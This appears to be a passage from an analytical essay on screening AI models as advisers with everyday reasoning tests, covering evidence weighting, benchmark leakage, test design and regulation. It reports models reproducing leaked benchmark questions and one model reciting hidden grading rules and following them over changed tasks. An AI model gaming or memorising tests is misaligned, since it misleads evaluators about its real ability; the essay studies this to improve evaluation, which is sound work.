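In the example of 100 systems, a fail is slightly stronger evidence than a pass. A fail multiplies the odds that a system is unfit by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, while a pass divides them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The difference can be much larger on other tests. In *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, Allred describes two imaginary tests. On one, everybody with a high score performs well and low scorers vary widely. On the other, low scorers perform predictably and high scorers vary. Both tests correlate with performance at 0.65, so the correlation alone can't distinguish them. The theory of situation models suggests that everyday tests resemble the second, because an adviser needs to notice requirements but also needs much else.

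A clean record can be stronger evidence about a model than a single failure, though people often assume the reverse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when this is true for safety tests. Kaur works at the research lab of a security vendor, but the mathematics is easy to check. Suppose an unfit model fails 10 per cent of the time and a fit one 5 per cent. Ten clean runs divide the odds that the model is unfit by about 1.7, while one failure in ten multiplies them by about 1.2, so the clean record is the stronger evidence. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, ten clean runs barely change the odds, and one failure in ten nearly doubles them.

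A single failure therefore deserves the most weight on a test that even unfit models rarely fail. Most of the models tested regularly failed the car wash question, so one wrong answer to it should lead to more questions rather than a rejection.

If an unfit adviser does $k$ times as much harm as a fit one does good, an organisation should use a system only when the odds that it is fit exceed $k$. In the example, those odds are 2.3 (70 to 30) before the test, 6.2 (56 to 9) after a pass and 0.67 (14 to 21) after a fail. The test can therefore change the decision only when $k$ is between 0.67 and 6.2. If $k$ is lower, the organisation should use even the systems that fail, and if it is higher, the organisation should use none of them.

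For high-stakes advice, $k$ is probably above that value. If $k$ is 20, the test would have to catch about 91 per cent of unfit systems, instead of 70, before a pass could justify using a system. Rejecting systems that fail could still save the organisation the expense of further testing, but it would sometimes mean rejecting a good adviser, as GPT-5's success at diagnosis shows.

### The human alternative

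The analysis so far leaves out the harm that rejecting a model can cause, since people who can't use it still have to get advice somewhere. Suppose a rejected model would give harmful advice to 8 per cent of patients, and the sources they use instead give it to 12 per cent. Rejecting the model then means that 120 of every 1,000 patients get harmful advice instead of 80. A strict screen makes such an increase more likely, because it also rejects more of the fit models.

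How serious the objection is depends on what people would use instead. MAI-DxO diagnosed far more of Microsoft's test cases correctly than doctors working alone, so refusing such a system could harm patients whose alternative is one generalist. But the British adults who used GPT-4o and similar models were no better at choosing the right level of care than the control group, so they would have lost nothing from a ban. In the statistics competition that Perrett and colleagues studied, the human alternative was better.

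Comparing average success rates leaves out the size and spread of errors. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, but a hospital that uses one model for every patient may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A model could therefore have a higher success rate than the average doctor and still cause a worse disaster.

A fair screen would hold human advisers to the same standard as models. More than a quarter of the people who answered the car wash question chose walking. A hospital would judge a doctor who gave that answer by how they treat patients, and would not dismiss them for it. Where the hospital can observe a model's advice on the same cases, it can compare the model with the doctor directly.

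## What a test for advisory use would need

Premise 5 is that an everyday reasoning test would still predict good advice once organisations used it to reject models. This is doubtful even if every developer is honest, because test questions often end up in training data by accident.

### How test questions get into training

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's developers searched their candidate training data for benchmark questions. They found some mathematics problems translated into Chinese, in some cases reworded to ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. They also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam copied, paraphrased and used as steps inside longer problems. The developers removed these, but a search for matching text would have missed the translations.

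Other developers seem to have been less careful. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which lack the later training that turns models into assistants. It gave each one a few solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers, although none of them was in its prompt. It reproduced 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, one of the commonsense benchmarks, and 96 per cent of a well-known programming test. The other three models reproduced none of OpenBookQA, and no model reproduced any of HellaSwag or Physical IQA.

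When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. That penalty is too harsh to show how much the leak raised ERNIE's scores. ERNIE originally got 493 of OpenBookQA's 500 questions right. It had reproduced 427 of the 500 and got 71 of the other 73 right. It might therefore have scored about as well without the leak, though it could also have seen those 73 in training without reproducing them.

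Leaks can also affect models that carry out tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, reports that Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules as if they were its instructions in 23 per cent of attempts, while its predecessor never did. When the auditors changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule, which is hard to explain by general knowledge. Another example is unconvincing as evidence of a leak, because the hidden rules were the vocal ranges for a four-part chorale, which are in any harmony textbook.

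Xiao and Cheng (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They ranked 47 public models by their scores on original benchmark questions and again by their scores on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no public model moved more than three places. Their method can detect cheating, because one of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 places when ranked by its score on the paraphrases.

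This is good evidence that leaks didn't distort the rankings of those 47 models, which are now old. But a screen has a pass mark, so if leaks add ten points to every model's score, more of the unfit models pass even though the ranking stays the same. The developers of those models also had no contract that depended on passing one particular test.

Song, Yan and colleagues looked for a different sign of leaks in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). They had copies of a model delete parts of each question and add noise before another copy answered it. Several models sometimes did better on these damaged questions than on faithfully copied ones, which Song and colleagues attribute to fragments that triggered recall of memorized material. However, several damaged versions together may have given the answering model more information, and the sample had only 100 questions.

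### Whether models learned the car wash question

Later results suggest that many chatbots had not learned the car wash question when Marina Danilevsky of IBM said they had. In May 2026, chorrocks ran it on 51 combinations of model, product and setting, and 21 failed outright. Four versions of GPT, from 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word with thinking switched off. In Opper AI's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

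A few models may have learned the question in training. In April, DeepSeek R1 first concluded that driving was the answer, then decided that the question was a riddle and switched to walking. After an update, it still called the question a riddle but recommended driving. chorrocks doesn't know whether DeepSeek trained the model on the question. The change could also be chance, since there was only one run before the update and one after.

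The clearest sign of such patching would be a model that passes the famous wording but fails close variants. In the test by Li and colleagues, models often failed a question about new tyres. This shows that the weakness persisted, but it does not show that the same models had memorised the car wash answer. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the car wash question for chorrocks and chose correctly in almost every CORE-100 scenario where a prerequisite applied, so its success seems to extend beyond the famous wording. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison that gives the same model the famous question and fresh variants before and after an update.

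### Testing the system that people use

A buyer can also test a model fairly and then use a product that sometimes answers without it. The experiment in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* began with a fault in InterviewMate, a product that coaches people for job interviews. InterviewMate compared each new question with stored ones, and a bug made any two questions of equal length look nearly identical. "Should I walk or drive" has as many characters as "tell me about yourself", so the product gave a stored answer without calling the model, a fault that no test of the model would have revealed.

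An earlier version of the product had recommended driving, but after Jo fixed the bug, the model recommended walking. In the months between, Jo had added instructions about style, length and exact numbers to the prompt, each of which was sensible for interview coaching. The user's profile may also have mattered, because the model passed none of 20 trials with one profile and six of 20 with another.

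Products built on the same model can also give different answers. chorrocks found that GPT-5.2 without thinking failed in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft Copilot, though the Copilot prompt also told it to use only its own reasoning. Mistral's chat assistant answered correctly in two of three modes in March and in none in May, after Mistral had replaced the model behind it. These are single runs, but they illustrate why a buyer should test the complete system, including its prompt and tools, and test it again whenever any part changes.

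### Building a test from the advice itself

An organisation that wants advice on embargoes can start by testing models on questions about embargoes. The best source is a random sample of its staff's requests, rather than questions chosen because models fail them.

Each request then becomes a pair of versions that differ in one decisive fact. Scoring the two versions together stops a habitually cautious model from passing. Good pairs take a lot of work to write. Li and colleagues had five raters judge each version and two auditors check that only the intended fact had changed, and they dropped 41 of 141 candidates. Their scenarios were errands, so an organisation writing pairs about embargoes should expect to drop a larger share.

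The system should give its forecast before its recommendation. This separates what it expects from what it advises and avoids the problem in InterviewMate, where the model answered first and reasoned afterwards. But the request for a forecast must not reveal the decisive fact. Asking how likely the rival is to find another supplier would prompt the system to think about suppliers. It is better to ask how likely the embargo is to achieve its goal and whose responses could change the result. If the finished product won't include a request for a forecast, the examiner should also run the test without it, since the request itself may improve the advice.

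The questions have to be private, and the organisation should replace them regularly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) gives some evidence that fresh questions help, because three leading models could fill in missing parts of newly generated questions much less often than missing parts of existing benchmark questions.

Even a new question can follow a familiar pattern. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts this as a kind of contamination, in which a model recognises a problem's structure and skips the reasoning the test is meant to measure. If every pair about embargoes depends on a third country's mills, a developer can train a model to look for mills. The decisive fact should therefore vary from pair to pair, and some questions should mention a third country that does not affect the answer.

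Finally, the test should include the people who will use the advice. An organisation could randomly choose half of a group of officials to use the system while the rest rely on their usual sources, then compare the two groups' forecasts and decisions. In the British medical study, the models did far better alone than people did with their help, so a test without users could greatly overestimate how well a system would work as an adviser.

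### One strategic pair, scored

Here is a question that an examiner could use:

> Your government supplies most of the steel plate that a rival uses for warships, and is considering an embargo. You lose 10 points if you impose the embargo. You gain 20 points if the rival launches fewer warships over the next three years. A neutral country has half-idle mills that make ship plate. You want the highest average score. Should you impose the embargo?

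The other version is the same except that the mills make rails. In both versions, the system first estimates the chance that the rival launches fewer warships, once with the embargo and once without it.

The examiner scores the answers with a simulation. Suppose that the rival finds a new supplier in 90 per cent of runs if the mills make ship plate, and in 10 per cent if they make rails. As in the earlier embargo example, the embargo works with probability 0.1 if the rival finds a supplier and 0.9 if it doesn't. Its overall chance of working is

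$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9=0.18\ \text{(plate)},\qquad 0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 0.9=0.82\ \text{(rails)}.$$

If the rival never cuts back without an embargo, imposing one is worth 0.18 × 20 − 10 = −6.4 points in the plate version and 0.82 × 20 − 10 = 6.4 in the rails version. The government should impose the embargo only if the mills make rails.

The table shows scores for four possible advisers. Forecast error is the average squared difference between the adviser's forecasts and the simulated chances of success. Average loss is the average number of points lost by following the advice instead of making the best choice.

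| Adviser | Forecasts (plate, rails) | Embargo? (plate, rails) | Forecast error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the decisive fact | 0.2, 0.8 | No, yes | 0.00 | 0 |
| Overlooks the mills | 0.8, 0.8 | Yes, yes | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| Foresees the problem but ignores it | 0.2, 0.8 | Yes, yes | 0.00 | 3.2 |
| Expects every embargo to fail | 0.2, 0.2 | No, no | 0.19 | 3.2 |

Only the adviser that uses the decisive fact has any selectivity. Distinguishing the adviser that overlooks the mills from the one that foresees the problem but ignores it requires their forecasts as well as their recommendations. With 20 points at stake and 10 deducted for imposing an embargo, the embargo makes sense only if its chance of working is above a half. An adviser that puts the chance at 0.2 and still recommends the embargo contradicts its own forecast. A government could still use that adviser's forecasts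 and make the decision itself.

Selectivity also gives the same bad score to an adviser that always recommends an embargo and one that never does. In this example they lose the same amount. But if fewer warships were worth 40 points, always recommending the embargo would lose 1.4 points on average and never recommending it would lose 11.4, even though the right answers would not change. The examiner should therefore report the loss as well as the selectivity.

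The right answers don't depend on the exact probabilities, which the examiner invented. With 20 points at stake, the answers hold as long as the rival's chance of finding a supplier is above a half in the plate version and below a half in the rails version. Independent experts might agree on that even if they disagree about the precise chance. The examiner can drop any pair on which they don't agree, but the test would then leave out the closest decisions. Forecasts about real embargoes can cover some of those, since they can later be checked against what happened.

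A single pair proves little, so the examiner needs many pairs, with repeated answers to each.

### Tests that check predicted consequences

Software offers the cleanest way to check a forecast, because an evaluator can run the code. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, studied programming agents whose changes to one part of a large system may break another part that depends on it. The agent's own tests can all pass while another team's program stops working. Su and colleagues made many such changes, recorded what broke, and trained a language model to predict the damage.

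Predictions were scored with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real breakages with few false alarms. The model scored 0.57 on artificial systems it hadn't seen, against 0.43 for a method that follows the recorded connections between programs. F1 was only about 0.2 for breakages through unrecorded connections in real software.

The researchers also turned predictions into decisions with a rule that assigns losses to errors. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for updating a program in advance, 10 for a breakage, and 0.3 for a check, and the chance of a breakage is 0.2. The expected loss is then 1 for updating and 2 for doing nothing. For checking first, it is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, because the agent updates the program only if the check shows that it would break, so the agent should check first. An adviser on embargoes faces the same choice when it could recommend gathering intelligence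 first.

This approach tests both the forecast and how useful it is to the person deciding. But a rival might respond to a decision by looking for another supplier, and a program won't respond that way when someone changes the code it depends on. Success with software is therefore weak evidence that a model can anticipate a rival.

People respond to changes in an economy, and *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by having households adjust their spending and working hours to economic conditions. The simulated and observed distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9 per cent. Forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the actual levels, but most economies don't change much in a year, so even a simple forecast of their level would be close. Sudden turning points, such as the 2020 pandemic, were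 harder to predict, which matters because an embargo is meant to cause a sudden change.

Language models then chose tax policies. Under an epidemic shock, models that could first try out policies in the simulation achieved 10.3 per cent higher simulated GDP than those that chose directly. Without the shock, the difference was 8.9 per cent. A model that can practise in a simulation should do well in it, whether or not the simulation resembles a real economy. The comparison with household and national data supports parts of the simulation, but nobody has compared the tax advice with what happened to a real country that followed it.

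*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, August 2026) contains the test closest in subject to strategic advice. It covers 96 public policies, from rent caps to platform privacy rules. Each policy has ratings for nine features, such as how easily people could game it and how hard it would be to reverse. The right response is to implement, modify, pilot or block the policy, with 24 cases of each, so a method that always recommends a pilot is right only a quarter of the time.

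Shu's overall score is

$$Q=0.42R+0.34M+0.14E+0.10B,$$

where $R$ is the share of side effects that a method identifies, $M$ gives partial credit for a nearly right response, $E$ is the share of exactly right responses, and $B$ rewards methods that don't add needless burdens. Shu's own method scored 0.945, ahead of 0.879 for the best alternative. But that alternative chose exactly the right response more often, in 95 per cent of cases against 88. Shu's method also named all seven possible kinds of side effect every time, so it never missed one, but only 42 per cent of those it named were among the important ones for the case. The partial credit is generous too. Always recommending a pilot scores 0.505, close to the 0.530 of a basic policy memo.

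None of the methods is a language model, and even the "generic LLM critique" is a fixed rule that imitates one. The rules work from the ratings, and no independent experts checked the ratings or the right responses, so a high score mostly shows that a rule agrees with Shu's coding. Shu acknowledges that the benchmark lacks an independent expert panel and hasn't been validated against real policy outcomes.

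The collection could still be a useful starting point. Examiners could give language models a description of each policy without the ratings, and have several experts code the cases separately. They would also have to disguise the policies or use new ones, because a model's training data may include how a famous rent cap turned out.

### The missing validation study

A domain test makes everyday screening less necessary, but it is expensive to write and mark. Giving the same systems both kinds of test in a validation study could show whether the everyday test is an acceptable substitute.

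*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared a language model's scores for sales conversations with verified purchases. The model scored 60 conversations between human sales staff and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service on seven qualities. Drawing out what the customer needed had a rank correlation of 0.37 with buying, and good pacing had a correlation of 0.35. Remembering what the customer had said earlier had a correlation of 0.02, although it sounds just as desirable. The overall score, which included all seven qualities, had a correlation of only 0.27.

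Their pilot had found the opposite. Across 14 human and AI conversations, higher scores went with fewer sales, largely because none of the AI conversations led to a sale. A study of advisers could produce a similarly misleading result if it mixed very different kinds of system. The choice of outcome also matters, because a purchase shows that the conversation worked for the company, not that the customer's child found a partner.

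For the validation study, the everyday test should use new pairs that cover all five kinds of prerequisite, with the original car wash question scored separately. The advice test should combine simulated strategic pairs, forecasts that can be checked against later events, and medical triage cases that independent doctors have marked. The two tests should use different formats, such as multiple choice in one and free answers in the other. Otherwise, a system could do well on both just by being good at the shared format, and the correlation would look stronger than it is.

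The number of systems depends on how reliable the tests are. Suppose that the true correlation, after controls, is 0.3 and each test has a reliability of 0.8. The expected result is then only about 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With $k$ control variables, the number of systems needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation $r$ is roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2+3+k.$$

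For $r=0.24$ and three controls, this is about 137, so 140 systems would be a reasonable target. Researchers have already compared more models than that on standard benchmarks. The systems should come from as many developers as possible, because closely related models make the same mistakes.

The three controls would be a general capability score, release date and whether the system reasons before it answers. The capability score should draw on many benchmarks. Otherwise, the everyday test could seem to improve the prediction just by measuring general ability again. The researchers should also fit their prediction on some developers' systems and check it on other developers' systems, as a buyer would have to.

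Researchers should state in advance which results would settle the question. With 140 systems, a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.17 either side of a correlation near zero. A result of zero would therefore rule out correlations much above 0.17, and a correlation of 0.17 would explain less than 3 per cent of the variation in advice that remains after the controls. That would be strong evidence against everyday screening. A correlation of 0.3 or more that also held for systems from unseen developers would support premise 3. A correlation of 0.15 would not settle the question.

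Testing premise 4 would need a separate analysis of the strongest systems. Among the best 25, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.53 or higher, even without controls, so it might not help a buyer choose between three leading models. The researchers should also report how many of the systems that failed the everyday test gave bad advice, because failing could be informative even if passing isn't.

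An experiment could test premises 1 and 5 more directly. Researchers would take 20 open-weight models, train one copy of each on thousands of everyday errand pairs and another on the same amount of unrelated text, and then test both copies on new errands and on advice. If the copies trained on errands improved at both, the two abilities would seem to share a cause. If they improved only at errands, premise 5 would not hold for any model whose developer trained it for the screen.

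### What official rules require

Official rules already require testing before some consequential uses, but they largely let developers and agencies choose the test. The European Union's AI Act lists emergency triage of patients among its high-risk uses. Developers of high-risk systems must test them before sale, against measures and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage.

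An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers US federal agencies that use AI as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agencies must test the system in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice, assess its impact, monitor it and arrange human oversight. An agency that can't inspect a model must at least send it questions and observe its answers.

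A car wash question alone would be hard to defend as a test of a triage system under either the AI Act or the memorandum, because it reflects neither the system's purpose nor its expected results. But the AI Act exempts military and national-security uses, and the memorandum exempts national-security systems, so neither requires an army to test an AI adviser on embargoes.
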